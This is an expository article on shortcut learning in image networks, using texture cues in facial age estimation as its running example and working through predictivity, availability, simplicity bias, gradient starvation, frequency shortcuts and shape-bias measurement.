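# Shortcut learning in image models: texture cues as a proxy for apparent age

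## Shortcuts, texture and the task of estimating age from a face

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to predict their target from a cue that works on the training data but fails once the link between cue and target changes. Researchers have found it in models that interpret X-rays, recognise animals and analyse text. Estimating age from a photograph of a face is a good case to study because the easiest cue to use, skin texture, is sound evidence in some pictures and misleading in others.

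In a hypothetical example, engineers train a neural network on thousands of studio portraits, each labelled with the sitter's age. The older sitters have wrinkles, creases and age spots, which appear as fine, high-contrast detail, while most of the younger ones have smooth skin. The network learns a rule close to "fine, high-contrast skin detail means old", which works well on new portraits from the same studio. The engineers then give it a grainy film photograph of a 24-year-old woman. The grain adds small light and dark specks to her cheeks and forehead, and the network estimates that she is in her thirties.

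*DEX* (Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool, 2015) describes an age estimator that won an international competition that year. It lists old photographs, dark images and glasses among the main causes of the estimator's failures, but does not trace any failure to grain. An overlaid texture can also affect how people judge age. In *Fourier Power Spectrum Characteristics of Face Photographs*, participants judged faces under a random pattern to be 1.2 years older on average than faces under a plain grey overlay. That pattern was blotchier than film grain, so the comparison is only approximate.

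### The intended rule and its rivals

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions, such as those of real use. The paper reaches this definition by narrowing down the set of all rules that could turn an image into an answer. Some of these rules give the right answers on the training images. Fewer also do so on new images drawn at random from the same source, which is the usual kind of test (an "i.i.d." test, for independent and identically distributed). Fewer still, including the intended rule, keep working when the test images differ systematically from the training images (an out-of-distribution, or "o.o.d.", test). Shortcuts are the rules that pass the i.i.d. test but fail the o.o.d. test.

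Geirhos and colleagues' toy example is a small network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, its performance fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the objects by position. Shape would also have solved the training task, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language article by three of the same researchers, concludes that nothing in the training set-up gives a reason to expect the network to use shape. People prefer shape, but the network has no access to that preference. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye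 of the beholder".

Age estimators show a similar gap between the two kinds of test. Paplhám and Franc (2023), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, trained a network on MORPH, a popular collection of face photographs. Its estimates were off by an average of 2.81 years on MORPH pictures of people it had not seen, and by 9.66 years on another collection, AgeDB. AgeDB is harder, which explains part of the gap, but a network trained on AgeDB itself was off by only 5.81 years there, which leaves almost four years to explain. The remaining gap is a reason to look for a shortcut, but it does not establish one, because a training set with little variety could also produce it. Paplhám and Franc give that second explanation and note that around 80% of the people in MORPH are African American.

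*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a tighter definition. The paper is about choosing the best algorithm for a task, but its definition works for any numerical target y, including age. It divides the input into a core part and a spurious part, and defines shortcut learning as reliance on the spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about y that the core part lacks. In deployment, y is independent of the spurious part given the core part, so the spurious part adds no information about y.

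Film grain could meet this condition, but wrinkles could hardly do so, because they carry some information about age in almost any setting. The looser definition of Geirhos and colleagues is more useful for faces because it applies the word "shortcut" to a rule rather than a cue. Under that definition, wrinkles themselves are not a shortcut, but a rule that uses only wrinkles may well be one.

### Texture, shape and spatial frequency

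A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. Shape means the outline of the face and the arrangement of its parts, such as the length of the jaw or the size of the nose relative to the whole. Texture means the fine local pattern of a surface, such as wrinkles, pores, stubble, or the grain of the film. A small patch of cheek cut from a photograph still shows texture but nearly nothing about the shape of the face.

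Spatial frequency quantifies this by counting how often the brightness along a row of pixels swings from light to dark and back. The unit is cycles per image. The shadows of the two eye sockets make a couple of slow swings, and stubble makes many quick ones. A picture 256 pixels wide can hold at most 128 cycles, because every cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark one. A low-pass filter removes the quick swings and keeps the slow ones, which blurs the picture.

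Komes, Schweinberger and Wiese (2015), in *Neural correlates of cognitive aging during the perception of facial age*, asked people to sort face photographs into young and old after filtering them at 30, 20 and 10 cycles per image, which removes wrinkles and smooths out local changes in skin colour. People were as quick at 30 cycles as with the unfiltered photographs, but slower with stronger filtering. The distinction was easy (the young faces averaged 22 years and the old ones 77), but Komes and colleagues also cite earlier work by George and Hole, in which low-pass filtering did not make people's age estimates less accurate. People can evidently use other cues when fine texture is missing. Whether a network can do so depends on what it has learned, and standard image networks rely so heavily on texture that they label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

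Texture and high spatial frequency overlap but are not the same. The edge of a jaw against a dark background is part of the face's shape but needs high frequencies to look sharp, while a broad patch of uneven pigment is texture at fairly low frequencies. "High contrast" also needs care. Porcheron, Mauger and Russell (2013), in *Aspects of Facial Contrast Decrease with Age*, found that some aspects of the contrast between facial features and the surrounding skin decrease with age in adult Caucasian women, and that artificially raising this contrast makes a face look younger. The rule in the illustration therefore holds, if at all, only for fine detail within the skin.

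### From a photograph to a number

DEX is more than ten years old, but its steps are easy to follow and many later age estimators keep most of them. A face detector searches the picture at a series of rotations, and the program turns the picture to the angle with the strongest detection. It then cuts out the face with a 40% margin on every side and resizes the result to 256 × 256 pixels, which limits how much texture reaches the network. With those margins, the face is about 142 pixels wide. If a real face is about 14 centimetres across, each pixel covers about a millimetre of skin, so the resized image can show deep wrinkles but not pores.

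Fine detail seems to matter for estimating age. Paplhám and Franc trained networks on pictures of 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side, and more pixels gave better estimates on all six of the collections they tested. Going from the smallest size to the largest reduced the error by 0.2 years on one collection and by almost 7 on another, with the rest in between. Cropping the picture down to the eyes and mouth increased the error by at most 0.6 years compared with showing the whole head. These results are consistent with much of the usable information being in fine detail, but a 64-pixel picture also blurs the shape of eyelids and lips, and a network designed for larger inputs may work badly on small ones.

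The evidence on alignment, which rotates and scales every face to a standard position, is less consistent. Paplhám and Franc found that it changed the average error by no more than 0.2 years. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) reports that it reduced one model's average error from 3.77 to 2.94 years. That model used a pretrained network with frozen weights, so it could not adapt to crooked faces, which may explain the difference.

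After the crop comes the network itself. Rothe and colleagues took one that others had trained to recognise objects, trained it further on about 260,000 photographs of celebrities with known birth dates, and then on the competition's own pictures. Its output is a list of 101 probabilities, one for each age from 0 to 100, which add up to 1. The estimate is the expected value of this list, that is, every age multiplied by its probability, all added together:

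E = 0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + … + 100·p₁₀₀

Suppose the network from the illustration is given two photographs of the same 24-year-old woman, one clean and one grainy, and assigns probability to only three ages. The numbers are made up.

| Photograph | Age 24 | Age 26 | Age 45 | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.8 + 7.8 = 24.6 |
| Grainy | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 9.6 + 5.2 + 18.0 = 32.8 |

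The network assigned no probability to 32 or 33. The estimate is a compromise between "mid-twenties" and "forty-five", and someone who sees only the final number cannot tell it from a confident prediction that the woman is 33.

Taking the expected value reduced DEX's average error slightly, to 3.22 years, compared with 3.35 for picking the single most probable age and 3.53 for a network that output one number directly. Without the celebrity photographs, the direct network performed best of the three, so the advantage doesn't always hold. The method is still in use. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) applies it to the models in the study that sort faces into age classes. The study also includes multimodal language models, which skip this last step. They receive a prompt for the person's apparent age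 and reply with a whole number.

### Average error and signed shift

Age estimators are usually scored by mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between estimated and true age, ignoring whether the estimate is too high or too low. For the 24-year-old woman, the absolute error is 0.6 years on the clean photograph and 8.8 on the grainy one. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), which covers tests of submitted algorithms at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that the best MAE on a common set of visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* described mean errors as still falling among the newest algorithms.

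Signed shift is a different quantity: the estimator's output for an altered photograph minus its output for the original. In the example, the grain produced a shift of 32.8 − 24.6 = +8.2 years. Sarridis and colleagues average this difference over many faces. It can be computed without knowing anyone's true age, which is convenient but means it cannot show whether either estimate was right. A signed shift is evidence that the network uses a cue and of the direction of the cue's effect, but it does not show whether using the cue is a mistake.

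Mean absolute error (MAE) can stay the same even when every age estimate shifts. Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues (2026), in *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs*, report that observers judge young adults about 4 years too old on average and old adults about 5 years too young, and that AI systems show the same pattern. An estimator with exactly these biases, tested on one young face and one old face, would have an MAE of 4.5 years. If a change to both pictures raised its estimates by 5 years, it would judge the young face 9 years too old and the old face correctly, but its MAE would still be 4.5 years. Ganel and colleagues want researchers to measure bias and scatter separately because MAE mixes the two.

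MAE is also a poor guide when an age limit is at stake because, as Hanaoka and colleagues point out, it does not measure how many estimates are far too high. On one set of application photographs in their study, an algorithm from the company ROC and one from Neurotechnology both had an MAE of 3.2 years for people aged 18 to 24. But ROC's algorithm estimated an age of 25 or over for 1.3% of boys aged 14 to 17, and Neurotechnology's did so for 15.7%.

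### Which age is the target?

"True age" can mean chronological age, the time since birth, or apparent age, the age a person looks. In practice, apparent age is the average of several people's guesses. The two ages can differ widely; for example, Rothe and colleagues show a 65-year-old who looked 51 and a 20-year-old who looked 29. In *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation*, Foitos, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) use 7,591 photographs with an average of 38 guesses each, and take the mean guess as the label. They also trained their networks to predict how much the guessers disagree, and found a typical standard deviation of about 4.2 years.

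The choice between the two targets determines what counts as a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines shortcuts relative to the task, which determines which features are relevant. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside that set is spurious, however strong it is, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The survey's running example is a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The background is spurious if the task is to sort the birds by their own characteristics, but if the task is to sort the same photographs by habitat, the background becomes the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one.

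Whether wrinkles count as a shortcut also depends, though less completely, on which age the network is meant to estimate. If the target is apparent age, wrinkles are part of looking old. People guess higher when they see them, and a network that does the same follows the intended rule. If the target is chronological age, wrinkles are only imperfect evidence. Foitos and colleagues note that heavy drinking and smoking speed up visible ageing, and Ganel and colleagues point out that wrinkles can make a young adult look older than they are.

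Texture cues are still good evidence of age. A child's face changes mostly through the growth of the skull, but the most dramatic changes in adults are in the skin, so an estimator for adults that ignored wrinkles would lose much of the information in a face. As Geirhos and colleagues remark about the cat with the elephant's skin, texture is an important attribute, and the problem arises when a model equates it with the whole object.

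### Lipstick, wrinkles and grain

Cues in a face photograph also differ in how they relate to age, which affects whether it is fair to criticize a network for using them.

Sarridis and colleagues call an attribute spurious if it predicts the label in the training data without being causally tied to the target. Lipstick is an example when the target is age. Adults wear it more often than children do, so it predicts age in a collection of photographs, but wearing it does not make a person older.

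Growing older causes wrinkles and facial hair, which is why Sarridis and colleagues treat facial hair as a separate problem. A beard is good evidence of adulthood, but a child can draw on stubble with a marker. Wrinkles are harder to draw convincingly, but retouching can hide them, and they vary widely among people of the same age. A network that ignored these cues completely would perform worse, so the question is how much it should rely on them.

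Grain, sharpness and compression are properties of the photograph, not the person, and they can mislead a network in two ways. First, grain may resemble wrinkles closely enough to trigger the network's rule for wrinkles, as in the illustration, even if the training set contained no grainy pictures. Second, image quality may be correlated with age in the training set, for instance if the older people were photographed with better cameras, and the network can then learn quality as a cue in its own right. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls this kind of correlation sampling-induced, because it comes from how the data was collected. The link between lipstick and adulthood would be world-induced, because it also exists outside the dataset.

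The choice of target also matters for lipstick and grain. Apparent age is whatever people guess, so a cue that changes people's guesses about a picture also changes the correct answer for it. Suppose film grain makes people add 1.2 years to their guesses, as the random pattern did. For the 24-year-old woman, about 7 of the 8.2 years would be unwarranted if the target is her apparent age in that photograph, and all 8.2 would be if the target is her chronological age.

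## Why training favours a texture cue

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a network's weights to minimise its average error over the training images. How heavily the trained network relies on a cue depends largely on how reliably the cue indicates the label in the training set and how easily the network can extract it from the image. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties predictivity and availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Skin texture is probably both highly predictive and highly available. Relying on a cue because it is predictive makes the best use of the training data, but a cue's availability can lead a network to use it in place of more predictive ones.

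### Predictivity: a model with two cues

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the people in a collection of photographs have a mean age of 40 years, with a standard deviation of 15. Each photograph has two cues to the person's age. The structure cue, from the proportions of the face, equals the true age plus a random error with a standard deviation of 8 years. The texture cue, from the skin, equals the true age plus a random error with a standard deviation of 4 years. The two errors are independent of each other and of age.

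A simple estimator takes a weighted average of the two readings and the mean age:

estimate = m·40 + s·structure + t·texture, with m + s + t = 1

Its mean squared error is the sum of three parts, one for each source of uncertainty:

MSE = 15²·m² + 8²·s² + 4²·t² = 225m² + 64s² + 16t²

The error is smallest when 225m = 64s = 16t. If one of these products were larger than another, moving a little weight from the source with the larger product to the source with the smaller one would reduce the error. Each weight is therefore proportional to the precision of its source, which is 1 divided by the variance. The precisions are 1/225 = 0.0044 for the mean age, 1/64 = 0.0156 for structure and 1/16 = 0.0625 for texture, for a total of 0.0826. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.05, 0.19 and 0.76. The mean squared error is then 1/0.0826 = 12.1, and its square root, the root-mean-square error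 (RMSE), is 3.5 years.

Without the texture cue, the same calculation gives structure a weight of 0.78 and an RMSE of 7.1 years. Texture therefore halves the error, and any procedure that minimises error on these photographs will use it heavily. (RMSE counts large misses more than the mean absolute error does. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the corresponding mean absolute errors are 2.8 and 5.6 years.)

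If film grain adds 10 years to the texture reading of every photograph, the estimate rises by 0.757 × 10 = 7.6 years. This constant bias adds to the existing scatter, so the RMSE becomes √(12.1 + 57.3) = 8.3 years, which is worse than if the estimator had never used texture.

| Estimator | Weight on structure | Weight on texture | RMSE, clean photographs | RMSE, texture reading 10 years too high |
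| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structure only | 0.78 | none | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Texture only | none | 0.93 | 3.9 | 10.1 |
| Both cues | 0.19 | 0.76 | 3.5 | 8.3 |

For a 24-year-old whose two readings are both exactly right, the estimator that uses both cues gives 24.9 years on the clean photograph, because the mean age pulls the estimate up slightly. It gives 32.4 on the grainy one. The structure-only estimator gives 27.5 on both.

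The error added by the grain cancels the benefit of using texture when the shift d is about 8.1 years. At that shift, (0.757d)² equals 49.8 − 12.1 = 37.7, the difference between the two mean squared errors on clean photographs. If the grain affects only some of the photographs, texture remains worth using at larger shifts. With a shift of 10 years, the estimator with both cues still has the lower overall mean squared error as long as fewer than about two thirds of the photographs are grainy.

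The estimator in this model has learned what it should from its training data. Its weights become a shortcut only when it is given photographs that differ from that data. Whether relying on texture was a mistake depends on how often grain occurs in those photographs and how much it affects the age estimates.

### Availability: cues that predict equally well

In the model, the estimator receives both readings directly. A real network has to learn detectors for wrinkles and facial proportions from pixel values, and some are much easier to learn than others.

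Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, isolated this effect by training networks on images in which several cues each predicted the label perfectly. For instance, every object with label 1 might be red, square and small, and every object with label 2 blue, round and large. They then tested which cue the networks had learned to use by showing them images whose cues disagreed, such as a small blue square.

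Scimeca and colleagues tested three kinds of network on drawings of simple shapes, and all three relied mainly on colour. Two of them, a plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer, did no better than chance by any other cue. The third, a convolutional network called ResNet-20, also made some use of scale, shape and orientation. The researchers then looked for the smallest version of ResNet-20 that could memorise the labels for each cue. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. This ranking agrees well with the networks' preferences. The researchers' explanation is that far more settings of a network's weights produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple one.

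They repeated the experiment on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, with ethnicity, gender and age as the competing cues, each divided into two categories. All three kinds of network relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, and least on age. No cue dominated as colour had done, and the three together did not account for the networks' accuracy when the cues agreed, so the networks had probably found another, unlabelled cue. The result is alarming for fairness, but it does not settle whether wrinkles are easier to learn than facial proportions, because age itself was one of the cues and the experiment did not compare the features that indicate it. The pictures were also only 64 pixels a side, too small to show much skin texture, which may partly explain why the networks relied least on age.

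### When an easy cue beats a better one

Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability separately. Their artificial data had a core feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that did so no more often. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying its signal before mixing both features into a list of 100 numbers. Because a good classifier should make some use of both features, as in the two-cue model, they measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than the statistically optimal classifier would.

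When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. This excess reliance grew with the number of layers. It was small in purely linear networks and larger in those with a nonlinear step between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in images. They drew a circle and a square, gave each a colour that carried one of the two features, and made one object larger than the other. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the larger object even when its colour was the less reliable guide. Wrinkles and pores can cover much of the forehead and cheeks, and a small patch is enough to detect them, whereas judging jaw length relative to the rest of the face requires comparing distant points. This is a good reason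 to expect skin texture to be highly available, although the experiment did not involve skin.

The researchers also reduced the background's availability in real photographs of birds. They trained networks to recognise waterbirds and landbirds in pictures where the background usually matched the type of bird. On test pictures where it didn't match, the networks made more mistakes than the background's reliability could justify. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing its colour each reduced these mistakes. The background was as predictive as before, so its availability must have caused part of the networks' reliance on it.

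Hermann and colleagues also derive a rule that a very wide network with a single ReLU layer is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of signal strength and separation between the classes. By this rule, a feature that is right 85% of the time overtakes one that is right 90% of the time once its signal is about 1.24 times as strong. Some of the experiments used a signal 64 times as strong. The rule gives only the direction of the bias, and its proof relies on several approximations.

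### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules even where more complicated ones are available. Researchers first used it to explain why large networks usually work on new data instead of just memorising the old. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that it can also do harm. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes. A feature that is low for one class and high for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose classes alternate in seven bands needs six.

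One test joined two pictures into a single image, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a car or truck below. Either half was enough to determine the label, but four standard image networks learned to use only the digit. Replacing the vehicles at random didn't change the networks' answers, while replacing the digits reduced their performance to chance. The vehicles were learnable too, since one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to learn from.

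In another test, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complicated feature could predict all of them. The networks still relied entirely on the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new data. Without the simple feature, networks of the same size learned the complicated features and reached 100%. Simplicity bias therefore made the networks less accurate even on the i.i.d. test, although the usual definition of a shortcut assumes that networks pass this test.

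These data sets were built to contain a sharp difference in difficulty between cues. Real faces may not have one, since no single cue dominated on UTKFace. Texture could also be both the easiest and the best cue to an adult's age, and simplicity bias would then only strengthen a preference that was already justified.

### Gradient starvation, step by step

One explanation for why an easy cue can keep a model from learning others is gradient starvation, a term introduced by *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In training by gradient descent, the program calculates for each photograph how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, the penalty for a wrong or uncertain answer. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

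A network that sorts faces into under 40 and over 40 is usually trained with a cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. Each photograph then produces a correction of strength 1 − p that passes back through the network.

1. At the start, the network is guessing. For a wrinkled 70-year-old, p is about 0.5, so the correction has a strength of 0.5.
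2. Detectors for skin texture are easy to build, so the early corrections mostly improve those.
3. Texture alone soon raises p to 0.99 for this photograph. The correction falls to 0.01, a fiftieth of what it was.
4. Every weight receives its share of the same correction. The weights that could have learned the shape of the jaw now also get a fiftieth of the original signal, although the jaw is as informative as before.
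5. Only faces that texture gets wrong, such as smooth-skinned older people, still send strong corrections. If there are few of them, the network may never learn to use the jaw properly.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. Under simplifying assumptions about the network, they prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples. In a small experiment, they trained a network to separate two curved groups of points. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. After a tiny shift that let a straight line separate the groups, it used almost only the horizontal axis. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation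 did not change this.

They found a similar pattern in celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. An ordinarily trained network was right 94.6% of the time on average but only 40.4% of the time for its worst group. Adding a penalty on very confident outputs, which keeps the corrections from fading, raised accuracy for that group to 83.2%, so the training pictures had contained enough information about hair colour. The researchers tuned the penalty separately for each hair colour, and that tuning accounts for part of the improvement.

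Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to learning chess from a book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every game. A network can fit the book perfectly by following the arrows. In their view, the problem is that nothing then requires the network to learn chess, not that it learns to follow the arrows.

For age in years, starvation should be less severe than in the example with two age groups. Texture can show that someone is over 40 but cannot reliably distinguish 43 from 46, so some error always remains. If the two-cue model is trained to minimise squared error, the initial pull on the structure weight is proportional to the covariance between structure and age, which is 225. Once the model has fitted texture, the pull is proportional to the covariance between structure and the remaining error, which is 14.9, or about a fifteenth as large. The structure weight still eventually reaches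 0.19 in this linear model, but learning structure after texture reduces the mean squared error by only 2.8, compared with 175 if structure is learned first. A real network must first build a detector for facial structure, and training might stop before it achieves such a small reduction.

### What theory covers when the target is a number

Age estimators often treat age as a number and train on squared error. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that squared error does not remove the problem. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a mathematical description of how a very wide network changes during training. It breaks the network's output into separate directions, and the error in each direction shrinks by its own factor:

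remaining error = e^(−ηλt)

Here t is the training time, η the learning rate and λ the eigenvalue of the direction, which measures how fast the network learns it. If one direction has ten times the eigenvalue of another, the slower direction has 63% of its initial error left when the faster one has 1%. Lim and colleagues prove that, in linear networks, features shared by most training examples have the larger eigenvalues.

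Such a feature also keeps more influence after training, provided the examples within each group vary. Their formula for a simple case with well-separated groups gives the weight of each group's feature. When the variance within groups is 0.5, the feature of a group with 47.5% of the examples gets a weight of 0.49, while that of a group with 2.5% gets only 0.05. When the variance is nearly zero (0.001), the weights are 1.00 and 0.96. In a face collection, older people with smooth skin might be such a small group, and people of the same age vary a great deal in appearance.

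*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies a numerical target directly. In its model, a core feature determines the target, apart from noise, and a spurious feature is correlated with the core feature but adds no information of its own. Camera quality could be such a spurious feature in a collection where it is correlated with age. By contrast, the texture cue in the two-cue model received weight because it added information.

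With enough data, ordinary linear regression gives the spurious feature no weight on average. Adding a ridge penalty, which punishes large weights, changes this. Spreading a prediction over two correlated inputs often incurs a smaller penalty than placing a large weight on one, so the spurious feature gets some weight. Bombari and Mondelli prove, under certain conditions on the data, that the penalty with the lowest error on new pictures from the same source as the training data lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature still rises with the penalty. An engineer who tunes the penalty on such pictures will therefore accept some reliance on the spurious feature without noticing. Bombari and Mondelli also show that a certain kind of very wide network behaves as if it had such a penalty even when nobody has set one.

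In this theory too, models give more weight to easy features. A feature is easier the more its variation is concentrated in a few consistent patterns, as with a blue background that looks much the same behind every boat. When the researchers processed backgrounds to spread this variation out, the model relied on them less.

All of these proofs concern networks much simpler than a working age estimator.

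| Source | Network in the proof | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shah and colleagues | One hidden layer | Two classes |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | Very wide, treated as linear in its weights | Two classes |
| Hermann and colleagues | Very wide, two layers | Two classes |
| Lim and colleagues | Linear | Two classes |
| Bombari and Mondelli | Linear, or very wide with only the last layer trained | A number |

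*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) likewise limits its rigorous definition of simplicity bias to networks with one hidden layer. The evidence for deep networks comes from experiments. Lim and colleagues, for example, measured ResNet-18 on several image collections and found that the shortcut labels were less predictive than the intended ones but more available.

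### Frequency shortcuts

If training favours simple rules, it matters which patterns in a photograph are simple. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) examined this in terms of spatial frequency. They made artificial images in four classes and restricted one class to a single band of frequencies. ResNet-18 learned that class first wherever the band lay, from lowest to highest. This preference depended on how clearly the band set the class apart from the others.

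Networks trained to predict numbers are known to learn low frequencies first, but this doesn't guarantee that an age estimator will learn the blurred outline of a face before the wrinkles. In that finding, frequency refers to how quickly the network's output varies as its input changes, not to how fine the detail in a picture is.

In real photographs, the researchers removed one frequency at a time and measured how much worse a trained network became at recognising each class. They then kept only the most important 5% of frequencies for a class. They call such a set a frequency shortcut if the network still recognises the class from it and also tends to assign that class to other pictures filtered the same way. Given only the zebra frequencies, ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of zebras and labelled 12% of the other pictures as zebras.

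The network's shortcut for recognising zebras was texture. It classified a person in zebra-print clothes as a zebra with 99.8% confidence, and a blend of 40% zebra print and 60% horse as a zebra with 97% confidence. It classified a plain horse, which has almost the same shape as a zebra, as an ox.

Removing one texture shortcut led the network to learn another shortcut based on shape. When the researchers trained the same network on pictures whose textures they had replaced, the share of zebras it recognised from 5% of the frequencies dropped to 6%. But it now recognised 98% of Siamese cats from their 5%, and mislabelled 55% of the other filtered pictures as Siamese cats.

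Whether a network uses texture to judge age depends on its training images, not on a built-in preference. A network trained on adults will favour texture if wrinkles separate the ages more simply than any other cue. Children's faces change mainly in their proportions, so for a collection of children the easiest rule may well use shape.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, developed a faster search that tests frequencies in groups. On the same ten classes, it found strong shortcuts for six, while the older method had found them for two. Testing frequencies one at a time had therefore missed cases where several work together. They also applied the search to networks trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of pictures of everyday objects, which has a thousand classes. Most of the shortcuts corresponded to textures. They helped when the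 test pictures kept the original textures and hurt when the pictures were cartoons, paintings or other renditions. In an extreme case, ResNet-18 recognised 94% of window screens from about 5% of the frequencies but only 66% from the complete pictures.

### Architecture, scale and pretraining

Recent work gives no reason to think that a different architecture solves the problem, though architectures differ in how much they rely on shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) planted artificial marks in training images and compared three kinds of network. Vision transformers, especially those without information about the position of each image patch, made almost no use of the real content when the marks were present. Convolutional networks trained at low learning rates were less likely to rely on the marks alone. These differences are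 compatible with the earlier finding by Scimeca and colleagues that face cues ranked the same in all the architectures they tried, because the same cue can be easiest for every network even if some depend on it more completely than others.

A network that relies strongly on a shortcut can still use other cues. The 2025 study of frequency shortcuts tested four ImageNet networks, and the one with the most shortcut learning, a transformer that begins with convolutional layers, also made the best use of other information in the pictures. Wang and colleagues conclude that a frequency shortcut does harm mainly when it stops a network from learning anything else.

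Larger models resist spurious cues less well than their general performance suggests. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares 194 publicly available models that link pictures with text. Model scale had a correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy but 0.48 with robustness to spurious cues. Larger models were still more robust on the whole, but the models also differed in training data and design, so these figures do not isolate the effect of size.

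The training method also matters. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) compares how strongly three transformers rely on parts of a picture outside the labelled object, and one relied on these parts less than the other two. This measure can detect reliance on the background, but not excessive reliance on the skin within a face.

Many age estimators, including DEX, start from a network pretrained to recognise objects. Hermann and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet also relied on available backgrounds, so pretraining did not remove the bias in their experiments. They also cite earlier work in which networks given two equally predictive features usually relied on the one that was easier to extract from the network before training began. Object recognition leaves a network with many texture detectors. If the earlier result carries over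 to faces, wrinkles would be easy for a pretrained age estimator to use even before it was trained on any age labels.

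## Measuring whether a network relies on texture or shape

In an ordinary photograph, texture and shape usually indicate the same answer. A cat has both a cat's fur and a cat's outline, so a correct label gives little evidence about which cue a network used. Researchers mainly separate the cues either by building images in which texture and shape disagree and recording which one the network's answer matches, or by weakening one cue at a time and measuring how far accuracy falls. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, the two methods have led to opposite conclusions about its reliance on texture. Nearly all of this work concerns objects, so it applies only indirectly to age estimation.

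### Cue-conflict images and the shape-bias score

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) introduced the test in which texture and shape cues disagree in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. CNNs (convolutional neural networks) were the usual image networks of the time.

1. The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. An animal's texture was a patch of its skin or fur, while a bottle's texture was a picture of many bottles side by side.
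2. They used only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, so each cue worked on its own.
3. A style-transfer program then redrew each object with the local patterns of a texture picture, which produced images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. There were 1,280 of these.
4. People and networks assigned each image to one of the 16 categories. People saw it for a fifth of a second and then clicked on an icon.
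5. The researchers counted the answers that matched the shape and those that matched the texture.

The score is the share of shape answers among the answers that matched either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. The four networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16), so all of them classified images by texture more often than by shape. After training on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, ResNet-50 scored 81%, so its architecture does not force it to favour texture.

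The shape bias formula ignores answers that match neither cue. In Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a ResNet-50 gave the shape answer for 11.7% of the images and the texture answer for 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7/60.1 = 19.5%, which leaves out the roughly 40% of answers that matched neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. Shape bias can also rise merely because a network has become worse at recognising textures.

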